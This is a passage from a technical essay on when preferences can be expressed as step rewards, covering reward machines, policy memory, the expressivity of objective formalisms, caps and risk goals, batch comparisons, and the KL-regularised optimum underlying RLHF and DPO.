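$$p\,(t\cdot A)+(1-p)\,B\;\sim\;p\,(t\cdot B)+(1-p)\,A,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}$$

where $t\cdot A$ means that $t$ happens first and $A$ follows, and $\sim$ means indifference. In terms of utility, putting $t$ in front multiplies the gap between $A$ and $B$ by $\gamma(t)$, whatever $A$ and $B$ are.

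Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy the four axioms and temporal $\gamma$-indifference if and only if a step reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$ represent them, with the empty history worth zero and

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

In the central step of the proof, let $B$ be the empty history, whose utility is zero. The axiom then becomes $u(t\cdot A)=u(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(A)$, and we can call $u(t)$ the reward for $t$. The discount $\gamma(t)$ may differ between transitions, so the formula covers ordinary discounting, undiscounted sums and tasks that end.

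**A goal that satisfies the axiom.** Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point by waiting an hour, and the wait halves the value of everything afterwards. Suppose also that future $A$ is worth 10 and future $B$ is worth 4. After the wait, $A$ is worth −1 + 5 = 4 and $B$ is worth −1 + 2 = 1, so the gap between them shrinks from 6 to 3, which corresponds to $\gamma=0.5$. The weights in the axiom are then 2/3 and 1/3. The left-hand side is (2/3)(4) + (1/3)(4) = 4, and the right-hand side is (2/3)(1) + (1/3)(10) = 4. The axiom holds with the same $\gamma$ for any other pair of futures.

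The goal of taking the same action twice breaks the axiom. People with this goal prefer *aa* to *ab* and *bb* to *ba*. Let the two futures be a single $a$ and a single $b$. Putting $a$ first makes $a$ the better future, and putting $b$ first makes $b$ better. Multiplying a gap by a number between 0 and 1 cannot reverse its direction or create a gap where there was none. So at least one of the two first actions has no suitable discount, whichever single action people prefer on its own, and even if they are indifferent. The "exclusive or" task breaks the axiom for the same reason, with the preferred second action reversed.

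### Other routes to a step reward

Bowling and colleagues built on two earlier sets of axioms. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh start from lotteries over finite trajectories and add one axiom, memorylessness. Under memorylessness, what happened before a state must not change which of two futures from that state is better. The utility of a trajectory whose first transition is $t$ then takes the form $r(t)+m(t)\,u(\text{rest})$, with a positive multiplier $m(t)$ that can exceed 1. To remove the multiplier, they need a stronger axiom, additivity, under which each part of a trajectory can be improved separately.

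Preferences can satisfy the memoryless axiom but not the additive one, even in fairly ordinary cases. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut worth 2 or a longer road worth 1, but the shortcut ruins half the cargo. It can then sell the cargo at a good market, where a full load is worth 10, or at a poor one, where it is worth 8. The good market is better after either road, so the preferences are memoryless. But the shortcut followed by the good market is worth 2 + 5 = 7, while the long road followed by the poor market is worth 1 + 8 = 9, even though the long road and the poor market are each the worse option taken alone. The preferences are therefore not additive.

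Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, compares options that each pair a state with the policy to follow from there. He avoids trajectories because they leave out what could have happened. For example, if a robot passes close to a dangerous area without entering it, someone judging the trajectory has to decide whether the risk should count. He admits that there is no obvious way to collect people's preferences about such pairs.

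| | Objects of preference | Main addition to the four axioms | Multiplier on the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis | a state and a policy | consistency between plans made before and after an action | positive, can exceed 1 |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | lotteries over trajectories | memorylessness | positive, can exceed 1 |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | lotteries over trajectories | additivity | always 1 |
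| Bowling and colleagues | lotteries over histories of observations and actions | temporal $\gamma$-indifference | between 0 and 1 |

Bowling and colleagues show that their axiom with $\gamma=1$ throughout is equivalent to additivity. If they let $\gamma$ take larger values, it becomes equivalent to memorylessness. (A discount of exactly zero is an exception, because it makes all futures equally good after that transition, which memorylessness forbids.)

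Whether the multiplier should be allowed to exceed 1 depends on which trajectories need a value. Earlier economists argued that it should not, because repeating the same transition forever would make utilities grow without limit. Pitis replies that many such sequences are impossible, like a chess game in which a player repeatedly makes the same pawn move, and that nobody needs preferences about them. He still requires discounting in the long run.

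Pitis also shows what goes wrong if the discount has to be the same everywhere. An agent walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path, and it can jump down but not climb back. Staying on the high path has a utility of 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, the only rewards that give the right values for the best plans imply a value of −30 for staying high and −20 for staying in the middle, which reverses their order. Pitis proves that, for any fixed discount factor below 1, some step reward makes the best policy optimal. So a fixed discount can meet the optimal-policy standard and still rank worse policies in the wrong order.

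Memorylessness and temporal $\gamma$-indifference are harder to defend as requirements of rationality than the original four axioms. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh find memorylessness reasonable because a state that contains everything relevant to predicting the future should also contain everything needed to compare futures. But comparing futures can require information that predicting them does not. Whether a robot has already apologised to a customer may have no effect on what happens next, yet it matters to whether the robot should apologise now. It isn't irrational for the designer to care about the earlier apology, even if the state doesn't record it.

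### Adding memory to the state

When a reward depends on earlier events, the designer can add the relevant history to the state. If the state contains the full history, every history-dependent reward is a step reward. But then the system never returns to the same state within a run, and the number of states grows very quickly. With three actions available at each step, there are 59,049 possible sequences of ten actions.

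Much less memory is usually enough. Pitis treats two histories as the same state if they end in the same place and lead to the same preferences about what to do next. For the deadline, it is enough to remember whether the summary has mentioned it zero times, once, or more than once. Some goals need much more memory, and Pitis notes that his construction can produce infinitely many states even when the environment has finitely many.

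*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) proposes a standard way to write down a finite memory. A reward machine has a finite set of memory states, including a starting state. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) defines it with two functions. The first takes the current memory state and the events that have just happened, and returns the next memory state. The second assigns a reward function to each memory state. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a robot that delivers mail. The robot earns nothing in the first memory state. Collecting the mail moves the machine to the second, where delivering the mail earns a reward.

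"Same action twice" needs only one remembered action:

| Memory | Action | Reward | Next memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | $a$ | 0 | $a$ |
| empty | $b$ | 0 | $b$ |
| $a$ | $a$ | 1 | end |
| $a$ | $b$ | 0 | end |
| $b$ | $a$ | 0 | end |
| $b$ | $b$ | 1 | end |

Without discounting, *aa* and *bb* now return 1, while *ab* and *ba* return 0. The earlier impossibility proof no longer applies, because choosing $a$ after $a$ and after $b$ are separate entries in the table. Remembering one action also lets a reward express the "exclusive or" task, by giving 1 whenever the current action differs from the last one.

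The reward is then a step reward over pairs of environment state and memory state, so standard learning algorithms apply, as *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) points out. Reward machines can handle sequences, loops and conditions. They cannot check a rule such as "use $a$ and $b$ equally often" over runs of unlimited length, because the difference between the two counts can become too large for any finite memory to track. A designer can instead add a running total to the state. Abel and Ho point to 2025 work of this kind by Ávila Pires and colleagues, which covers goals such as keeping a total within a given range.

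### The policy needs the memory too

A reward can depend on history that the policy has no access to. Suppose a designer wants the system to produce *aa* half the time and *bb* half the time, for instance to give both of a day's shifts to one of two teams chosen at random. A policy without memory chooses $a$ with the same probability $p$ at both steps, so it produces *aa* with probability $p^2$ and *bb* with probability $(1-p)^2$. For *aa* to have probability 1/2, $p$ must be about 0.71, but then *bb* has a probability of only about 0.09.

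A policy that knows which step it is on, but not its earlier action, still can't meet the target. Let $p$ and $q$ be its probabilities of choosing $a$ at the two steps. The target requires $pq=1/2$ and $(1-p)(1-q)=1/2$. Expanding the second equation and substituting the first gives $p+q=1$, but two numbers that add up to 1 have a product of at most 1/4, so $pq$ cannot be 1/2. A policy that remembers one action can meet the target by picking the first action uniformly at random and repeating it.

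Sometimes the best policy also needs memory. In an example adapted from Bowling and colleagues, the system first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability. It then adds either 0 or 1, and scores 1 if the total is 1. A policy that remembers the first number can always succeed by adding the other number, but a policy without access to the first number succeeds half the time whatever it adds.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that under memorylessness, the utility of a run is the utility of its past plus a positive multiplier times the utility of its future. Once the past has happened, its utility and the multiplier are fixed, so the best continuation depends only on the current state. Some optimal policy therefore needs no memory, provided the values of all policies exist.

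### Language models and the edge of the text

Most of these difficulties disappear within a single answer. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and its input at each token includes the prompt and everything it has written so far. If we treat that text as the state, any score for the complete answer is also a step reward that is zero for every token except the last, which gets the full score. The same text gives the policy the memory it needs to state the deadline only once, or to choose metric units in the first sentence and keep to them.

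The distinction matters again when the text the model can read lacks something relevant. In a very long task, early text may no longer fit in the model's context, the limited text it can take in at once. Suppose a model writes a report in two parts and cannot see the first while writing the second. A reader of the whole report can easily score it on whether it mentions the deadline exactly once. The model can still meet this requirement, if its context shows which part it is writing, by always mentioning the deadline in part one and never in part two.

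Scores that depend on several separate sessions are harder to satisfy, because the model may not be able to tell the sessions apart. Suppose it should remind a user about something in exactly one of two identical sessions. If it gives the reminder with probability $p$ in each, it succeeds with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. To do better, it needs a saved note from the first session.

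Some of what people care about never appears in the text. An AI agent might run a command that deletes the wrong file, while its transcript records only that the command finished. A person who looks in the folder will judge the run differently from a reward model that reads the transcript. A longer context would not help unless the agent first checked the folder, because until then neither the policy nor the reward model has observed the deletion.

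### Learning the memory from labels

A designer who writes a reward machine has to know what information it should keep. In two lines of experiments, researchers tried to have a model learn this instead. Early and colleagues assumed that a person watching a run carries hidden information forward from step to step, and they trained a network with a similar memory. The network updated two numbers after each step and used them to calculate the reward. On the task with the key and the treasure, plots of these numbers showed separate clusters for before and after the agent collected the key. On another task, the treasure gave a reward of −1 per step until step 50 and +1 per step afterwards, and the numbers tracked the passing of time.

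They also tested whether the policy needed the memory. In the main setup, the agent received the reward network's two numbers along with the reward. Agents trained on the true reward but shown only the ordinary state did poorly. This supports the argument above, since their reward was correct and they lacked only the memory. On two of the five tasks, agents with the best learned model outperformed agents given the true reward and the true hidden information, possibly because the learned memory was easier to use.

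To test how human error would affect the models, Early and colleagues randomly swapped some of their program-generated labels between trajectories. On nearly every measure, their best model outperformed the step-reward model with perfect labels until they had swapped at least 30% of the best model's labels. Real human errors tend to follow patterns, so they would probably do more damage than random swaps.

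Kim and colleagues trained their Preference Transformer on choices made by people. It calculates a reward $\hat r_t$ from everything in the clip up to step $t$ and a weight $w_t$ from the entire clip, and puts the weighted sum $\sum_t w_t\hat r_t$ into the Bradley-Terry formula. The weights allow for people who judge a clip mainly by a few striking moments. On four simulated walking and hopping tasks, policies had an average score of 62.4 when trained with a step-reward model, 71.0 with the simpler memory-based model, 83.7 with the Preference Transformer and 84.4 with the benchmark's own reward.

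It is tempting to put these gains down to memory, but the maze results count against that. The simpler memory-based model had a slightly higher average than the step-reward model there, and the whole advantage came from one maze:

| Maze | Step reward | Simple memory | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| medium, play | 31.1 | 62.9 | 70.1 |
| medium, diverse | 19.4 | 20.1 | 65.3 |
| large, play | 24.3 | 14.1 | 42.4 |
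| large, diverse | 5.9 | 0.0 | 19.6 |

Both models in the last two columns can use the history, yet one did far better. The Preference Transformer also has the weights and a different architecture, so its scores do not show how much people's choices depended on earlier events. Its training procedure also differs from Early and colleagues'. The reward model labels each step using a fixed number of recent transitions, drops the weights, and leaves the policy's own state unchanged. A policy trained this way could receive different rewards for the same action even when the state it observes is the same.

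More recent work has tended to get the history from a formal description of the task. In *RLAF* (2025), a finite-state machine replaces the human rater and picks the better of two trajectory segments, and a reward model learns from its choices. The researchers report that this often outperformed reward machines in grid worlds and continuous environments. They also prove that the learned policy is close to optimal for the history-dependent goal if the preferences are consistent, the reward model can express what it has to learn, and the system explores enough. Someone must still write the finite-state machine, so the method is most useful when a designer already knows which events matter.

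In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), users also explain their choices, but the reward still depends on a single state and action. If a user rejects a clip because the robot picked up the same cup twice, such a reward can reflect that reason only if the state records the first pickup.

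## Goals that no score of single trajectories can state

A trajectory score can depend on everything that happens in a run, but training ranks policies by their average score. Some goals concern how a policy behaves across many runs, such as succeeding at least half the time or sharing something fairly between two people. Not all of these goals can be expressed as an average of single-run scores.

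### Seventeen ways to state an objective

In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues compare 17 ways of stating an objective. Each of them produces an ordering of policies, possibly with ties. Write $\mathrm{Ord}_X(E)$ for the set of orderings that formalism $X$ can produce in environment $E$. Then $X$ is at least as expressive as $Y$ if

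$$\mathrm{Ord}_X(E)\supseteq \mathrm{Ord}_Y(E)\quad\text{for every environment } E \text{ with finitely many states and actions}$$

The researchers determine whether $X$ can express $Y$ for all 289 ordered pairs of the 17 formalisms, including each formalism paired with itself. One environment is enough to prove that $X$ cannot express $Y$, so a negative result may rest on a single small example, and it does not show how often the problem comes up in practice.

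Seven of the formalisms matter most here:

| Formalism | How it values a policy | An ordering it cannot always produce |
|---|---|---|
| Step reward | expected discounted sum | the "exclusive or" task |
| Limit-average reward | long-run average reward per step | a preference about the first step only |
| Temporal logic | probability that a formula comes true | three different ranks for deterministic policies |
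| Reward machine | expected discounted sum, with a finite memory | "reach the goal eventually" |
| Trajectory score | average score of a run | "succeed at least half the time" |
| Function of occupancy measures | any number, based on how often the policy makes each transition | one aim first, another only to break ties |
| Policy ordering | the designer ranks policies directly | none |

Trajectory scores can produce every ordering that the four formalisms above them in the table can. Among those four, reward machines can produce every ordering that step rewards can, but this is the only case where one can replace another.

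The task "reach the goal eventually" shows why temporal-logic formulas and reward machines are not interchangeable. Suppose a robot can wait or go at each step, and going takes it to the goal. If it goes with any probability above zero, it is certain to arrive eventually; otherwise it never arrives. So all policies that sometimes go are equally good, and all are better than always waiting. A temporal-logic formula can produce this ordering, but the discounted return of a reward machine cannot. That return changes smoothly with the robot's probabilities, so if it is the same for every probability above zero, it must have the same value at zero, and it can't rank always waiting below the other policies.

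Some of the 17 are equivalent, leaving 11 distinct levels. For instance, a suitable function of an ordinary discounted return can reproduce any trajectory score. The designer chooses step rewards so that no two trajectories have the same return, and the function then assigns each return the desired value. This requires numbers of unlimited precision. Similarly, a function of several expected returns can reproduce any function of occupancy measures, but it may need one reward for every possible transition. With 20 states and 3 actions, that is 1,200 rewards. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that technicalities like these limit the practical meaning of their results.

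They also consider only policies without memory. All their negative results carry over to policies with memory, but some of the positive ones do not. For example, suppose one policy produces *aa* or *bb* with equal probability and another produces *ab* or *ba* with equal probability. Both choose $a$ half the time at each step, so they have the same occupancy measure. A reward machine for "same action twice" gives the first policy 1 and the second 0, but any function of occupancy measures must give both the same value. For a language model writing a single answer, the restriction matters little because the text so far is part of the state.

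RLHF is not one of the 17 formalisms, so its place in this order is inferred from the form of its reward model. The robot training by Christiano and colleagues belongs with step rewards, and InstructGPT with trajectory scores. The KL penalty complicates this because it depends on the policy's probabilities as well as on what happens in a run. It corresponds to another formalism in the comparison, regularised reinforcement learning, which subtracts a function of the policy's action probabilities at each step. The part of the penalty that involves the reference model can go into the reward as $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which leaves a bonus for spreading probability evenly. Regularised objectives can produce orderings of policies that no trajectory score can. But the developer sets the penalty in advance and people's comparisons don't change its form, so the comparisons still contribute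 only a trajectory score.

### At least one half

Suppose a system chooses action $A$, which leads to a desired outcome, with probability $p$, and otherwise chooses $B$, which doesn't. The goal is to reach the outcome with probability at least one half. All policies that do so are equally good, and all others are equally bad. If the two possible runs have scores $f(A)$ and $f(B)$, the value of a policy is

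$$V(p)=p\,f(A)+(1-p)\,f(B)$$

Suppose the goal is to succeed at least half the time, and let $f(A)$ and $f(B)$ be the scores of a successful and a failed trajectory. Certain success and a success rate of one half are equally good under this goal, so their average scores must be equal, which gives $f(A)=\tfrac12 f(A)+\tfrac12 f(B)$ and hence $f(A)=f(B)$. Certain failure then has the same value as certain success, even though it does not meet the goal, so no trajectory score expresses this ordering through its average. We can express it by scoring success 1 and failure 0, taking the average, and then checking whether the average is at least 0.5.

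The goal also breaks the independence axiom. Under this goal, certain success is as good as a coin flip between success and failure. Independence requires them to remain equally good when each is mixed equally with certain failure. But the mixture with certain success has a success rate of one half, which is acceptable, while the mixture with the coin flip has a success rate of one quarter, which is not.

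How much this matters depends on what it means to "express" a goal. If the designer only wants every acceptable policy to score higher than every unacceptable one, a score of 1 for success is enough. Training will then push the success rate towards 100%, which the designer also accepts. The score's failure to rate all acceptable policies equally matters when raising the success rate past one half has a drawback, or when the goal also has an upper limit. No score can meet even the looser standard for a goal of succeeding between 40% and 60% of the time, because an average score that changes steadily from one extreme to the other can't be highest only in the middle.

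### Several objectives

Skalse and Abate study goals with several rewards, where a rule turns a policy's expected returns, $J_1,\dots,J_k$, into one ordering of policies. They prove that if any step reward produces that ordering, so does a weighted sum of the original rewards, $w_1R_1+\dots+w_kR_k$. This again follows because expected return is linear in the occupancy measure. Policies with the same $J_1,\dots,J_k$ tie in the ordering, so the step reward must give them equal expected returns, and a linear function with this property is a weighted sum of $J_1,\dots,J_k$, possibly plus a constant.

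This rules out many natural ways of combining objectives. Skalse and Abate give four examples:

- Maximise one reward, and use the next only to break ties.
- Judge each policy by its lowest expected return.
- Count how many of the expected returns reach their thresholds.
- Maximise one reward, provided that the expected return of another reaches a threshold.

In a fixed environment, a step reward cannot express any of these goals except in degenerate cases, such as when the same reward always has the lowest expected return. The goal of succeeding at least half the time is the simplest counting threshold.

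A delivery robot illustrates the last rule. On each shift, it can hurry, which delivers 10 parcels with an 8% chance of an accident, or go slowly, which delivers 6 with no accidents. The owner wants as many parcels as possible with an accident rate of at most 5%. The best policy is to hurry on a random 62.5% of shifts, which gives an accident rate of 5% and an average of 8.5 parcels. Suppose we score each shift by the parcels delivered, minus a penalty for an accident. With a penalty of 50 parcels, hurrying scores an average of 10 − 4 = 6, the same as going slowly, so every mixture of the two ties. Always hurrying is best if the penalty is lower, and always going slowly is best if it is higher. This mixed policy can therefore be optimal only if always hurrying, which breaks the 5% cap, is optimal too.

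A trajectory score can't express any of the four rules when they apply to averages across runs, but it can when they apply within each run. Suppose a scheduler has ten hours of computing time to give to two teams each day, and the designer wants to maximise the smaller share. If the designer compares average shares, giving all ten hours to a randomly chosen team is as good as giving each team five. If the designer compares each day's shares, the random choice scores 0 and the even split scores 5, and a trajectory score can represent this difference. The instruction "treat both teams equally" could refer to either comparison.

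The tie-breaking rule is the hardest of the four to express. Subramani and colleagues prove that in some environments no function that assigns each policy a number can represent it. Such a function would need a non-overlapping range of numbers for each possible value of the first return, so that it could rank policies with that value by their second return. Each range would contain a fraction, but there are more possible values of the first return than there are fractions.

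### Risk, and what might have happened

Someone who dislikes risk might prefer a certain return of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually represent this preference by applying a function that flattens out at higher values. With a square root, for example, the certain return is worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that a designer cannot build this attitude into a new step reward when the discount factor is at least 0.5. If two step rewards then rank all infinite trajectories the same way, the return under one must equal the return under the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. The square root and the other standard risk-averse functions do not have that form.

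A trajectory score can easily express these goals, because it can be the square root of the return. A step reward can sometimes express them too, because the environment may rule out many trajectories. If the possible paths form a tree, so that the system never returns to an earlier state, the designer can build any transformation of the return into the rewards along the branches. A language model's possible answers form such a tree. Skalse and Abate don't think this helps much in general, because the designer must know the environment in detail and the resulting reward may be wrong in another one.

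Some attitudes to risk depend on how returns vary across runs. For example, someone might want returns to vary as little as possible, whatever their average. A policy that always returns 0 and one that always returns 10 both have zero variance, but flipping a coin before each run to choose between them gives a variance of 25. Any trajectory score that rates the two policies equally gives the coin flip the same average score, so no trajectory score can express this goal.

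Skalse and Abate also describe modal tasks, which depend on what the system could have done. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state", which doesn't require the system to go back. In a fixed environment, a step reward can express this task by penalising every state from which the system can't return to the start. No single step reward can express a modal task across environments, unless the task doesn't actually depend on how the environment works. Scoring whole trajectories doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose a robot walks through a door in two buildings, and in one of them the door locks behind it. If the robot never tries the door again, the recorded trajectories can be identical. In that case they get the same score, even though the robot can go back through the door in only one building.

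| Goal | Can a trajectory score express it? | Where does a step reward fail? |
|---|---|---|
| a threshold, cap or worst case applied to averages | no | within a fixed environment |
| the same rules applied within each run | yes | within some fixed environments |
| a risk-averse function of the return | yes | within some fixed environments, but not in a tree |
| keeping an option open | yes in a known environment, not across environments | only across environments |

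Raters who know the building could mark down the robot that locks itself in, but the reward model may not have access to what they know. Skalse and Abate sketch another approach, which they did not test. The system separately learns a value for each state that measures how well it could perform an additional task from there, such as getting back to the start. The main reward can then fall to zero when that value does.

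### Are such goals unreasonable?

Subramani and colleagues describe an argument for dismissing any goal that breaks the independence axiom. When only finitely many trajectories are possible, a designer who judges policies by their lotteries over trajectories and accepts independence and continuity may gain little from a formalism more expressive than trajectory scores.

A cap is troubling because it can make the owner's preference depend on whether they are asked before or after the delivery robot leaves its dock. The owner prefers going slowly to hurrying, since hurrying has an accident rate of 8%, which is above the cap. Suppose the robot stays in its dock on half of all shifts, chosen at random. Over all shifts, hurrying when it does go out gives an average of 5 parcels and an accident rate of 4%, while going slowly gives 3 parcels. The owner now prefers hurrying, because 4% is within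 the cap. But once the robot has left the dock, its chance of an accident is 8% again, and an owner who applied the cap at that point would tell it to slow down.

Defenders of caps can reply that the limit applies to the policy as a whole and that the owner should not apply it again halfway through. This is consistent, but someone must then decide which shifts count as part of the same policy. A robot with a 5% cap per year will behave differently from one with a 5% cap per shift.

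Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that living things pursue goals of this kind. Body temperature and acidity have lethal limits, so an animal needs to keep them within bounds rather than maximise them. Their example of such a goal is to "gather food while keeping risk within a survival budget". They point out that the best policy for it may have to be random, such as foraging half the time, whereas an expected scalar reward always has some optimal policy that isn't random. They accept Bowling and colleagues' theorem about when rewards can represent preferences, and dispute only whether its axioms describe biological goals.

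It is less clear that a designer should want such a cap. An animal's death is an event within a single run, so a trajectory score can give it a very low value and trade it off against food. A cap adds something only if the designer cares about the accident rate itself, or can say what rate is tolerable but not how many parcels an accident is worth. Designers seem to be in the latter position often, and a cap is then a sensible way to state the goal, even if a fixed trade-off between accidents and parcels would be more coherent.

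Fairness is a harder case for the axioms. Suppose two patients need the only dose of a drug and have equal claims to it. Many people would rather toss a coin than always give it to the first patient. But if the two outcomes are equally good, the independence axiom implies that the coin toss is exactly as good as either. The usual reply is to describe the outcomes more fully, so that "received the drug after a fair draw" differs from "received the drug through favouritism". A trajectory score can then reward the fair draw, but only if the trajectory records it. When a language model picks a name from a list, its answer doesn't show whether the other names had a chance. Abel and Ho regard the choice of axioms as an open area for research, which seems right for fairness between outcomes.

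### Comparing batches instead of single outputs

If a goal concerns how a policy behaves across runs, people could compare batches of outputs, lotteries or whole policies. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) discusses batches. If someone asks an image model for "a software engineer", there may be no reason to prefer a picture of a woman to a picture of a man, but there can be a reason to prefer a varied set of pictures. The same is true for a language model that should pick a digit from 0 to 9 at random.

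The method builds on direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model and calculates each output's reward from the policy's own probabilities. To compare two groups, the method replaces the reward of a single output with the average reward of the group. Averaging limits what the comparisons can convey. Let $w$ and $m$ be the rewards for a picture of a woman and a picture of a man, and suppose people prefer a mixed pair to two women and also to two men. To fit these preferences, $(w+m)/2$ would have to be greater than both $w$ and $m$, which is impossible.

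Training on such comparisons may still make the pictures more varied. Suppose the reference model draws men 80% of the time, and people compare mixed pairs with uniform pairs, each kind appearing as often as the model produces it. Pairs of men are then 16 times as common as pairs of women, so the best fit gives women a higher reward, by $2\ln 16$, or about 5.5. The policy will draw more women, but it is rewarded for drawing women, not for variety. How close it gets to an even split depends on the strength of the KL penalty.

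*Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024) also compares sets of answers. It supposes that one answer is drawn from the two sets combined, with each answer's chance proportional to the exponential of its score, and models the preference as the probability that this answer comes from the better set. Each answer still has its own score, so a mixed pair can't beat both uniform pairs here either. In *Promptable Behaviors* (2023), people compare groups of trajectories, and a group wins if it is better in a large enough share of the pairings. A theorem gives the group size needed for a reliable result, and by its formula, cutting the allowed error from 5% to 0.5% roughly doubles that size. The system uses the results to estimate a user's weights on several objectives. Comparing groups makes these estimates more reliable, but a step reward can already express a weighted sum of objectives.

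To state a goal about variety or proportions, the score has to belong to the batch as a whole. With two pictures, a score of 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise has an average of $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of drawing a woman. This is highest at one half, as intended. Larger batches can approximate the goal of succeeding at least half the time, if a batch scores 1 when most of its outputs succeed:

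| Success rate of the policy | Average score, single output | Average score, batch of 11 | Average score, batch of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.97 | over 0.99 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With 101 outputs, the score is almost the same for all success rates from 60% upwards, although no finite batch reproduces the threshold exactly. Larger batches require much more reading. Someone has to read 22 answers to give a single verdict on two batches of 11, and 202 answers for two batches of 101. Optimisation also gets harder. If a policy succeeds 10% of the time, only about 3 in 10,000 batches of 11 contain a majority of successes, so nearly every batch scores 0 and training gets almost no signal.

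Comparing whole policies avoids the problem of choosing a batch size, but people can only judge a policy from samples of its behaviour or statistics about it. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms is practical to optimise in general, though they did not study this.

When people can judge each output separately, it is usually cheaper to do so and apply the rule to the averages afterwards. Skalse and Abate suggest a way to train on such a goal, provided that it is a smooth function $U$ of the expected returns. The gradient, which is the direction in which training should change the policy's parameters $\theta$, is

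$$\nabla_\theta U=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\partial U}{\partial J_i}\,\nabla_\theta J_i$$

At each moment this is ordinary training on a weighted sum of rewards, but the weights change as the policy does. If $U=J_1\times J_2$ and two teams receive averages of 8 and 2 hours, an extra hour for the second team counts four times as much as one for the first. The weights move closer together as the averages do. Skalse and Abate leave this general method for future work, but point to existing algorithms for particular goals, including caps and tie-breaking rules. A designer could learn the separate rewards for such an algorithm from people's comparisons, but would have to state the cap or tie-breaking rule directly.

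## Which policy a reward picks out near a reference model

The best policy for the delivery robot with a 5% accident cap was to hurry on a random 62.5% of shifts. If training only maximises the average score, no way of scoring single shifts can make that mixture the only best policy. With a KL penalty, there is exactly one best policy, and it gives some probability to everything the reference model does. A suitable reward can then set the share of hurried shifts to 62.5%, or to any other value strictly between 0 and 100%. But in RLHF the reward comes from people's choices, which may not produce the reward that would make the target policy best.

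### The optimal policy

For a single prompt, the objective is the expected reward minus the penalty. Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, we can move the reward inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominators on the right do not usually add up to 1. Dividing each of them by their sum, $Z$, gives a policy:

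$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) give essentially this proof in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* and conclude that training with a KL penalty amounts to matching a particular distribution.

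In the running example, answers A, B and C have rewards of 0, ln 2 and ln 4, and the reference model gives each a third of the time. At $\beta=1$ the weights are 1, 2 and 4, so the optimal probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. At $\beta=0.1$ each of these weights is raised to the tenth power, giving 1, 1,024 and 1,048,576.

| Penalty strength | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=10$ | 31.1% | 33.3% | 35.7% |
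| $\beta=1$ | 14.3% | 28.6% | 57.1% |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The last equation also ranks every other policy by its divergence from $\pi^*$. Suppose the reward makes hurrying on 62.5% of shifts optimal. The divergence from that policy is 0.012 for hurrying on 70% of shifts and 0.021 for hurrying on 52.5%. The objective therefore ranks 70%, which breaks the cap, above 52.5%, which stays within it. With the penalty, a reward can specify the target policy but not the set of policies within the cap.

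### From a policy back to a reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives the reward that makes any chosen policy optimal:

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

We can drop the last term because it is the same for every answer to a prompt and so affects neither comparisons nor the optimum. The formula works for every policy that gives positive probability to exactly the same answers as the reference model. For instance, if the reference robot hurries on half its shifts, the optimal policy hurries on 62.5% of them when hurrying has a reward advantage of $\beta\ln(0.625/0.375)$, or about 0.05 at $\beta=0.1$.

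This identity is the basis of direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, substitute it into the Bradley-Terry formula, where $Z$ cancels:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\Big)$$

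Developers can now fit the policy itself by maximum likelihood, just as they would fit a reward model. They don't need to compute $Z$, which would require a sum over all possible answers. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this loses no generality, because every reward corresponds to some policy once we ignore a constant for each prompt. (The proof assumes that the network can represent that policy.)

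DPO also worked in practice. On a summarisation task, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm normally used in RLHF. But DPO has the same optimum as RLHF when both use the same comparisons, reference model and $\beta$, so it does not widen the range of policies that human comparisons can specify.

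### The reward that people's choices supply

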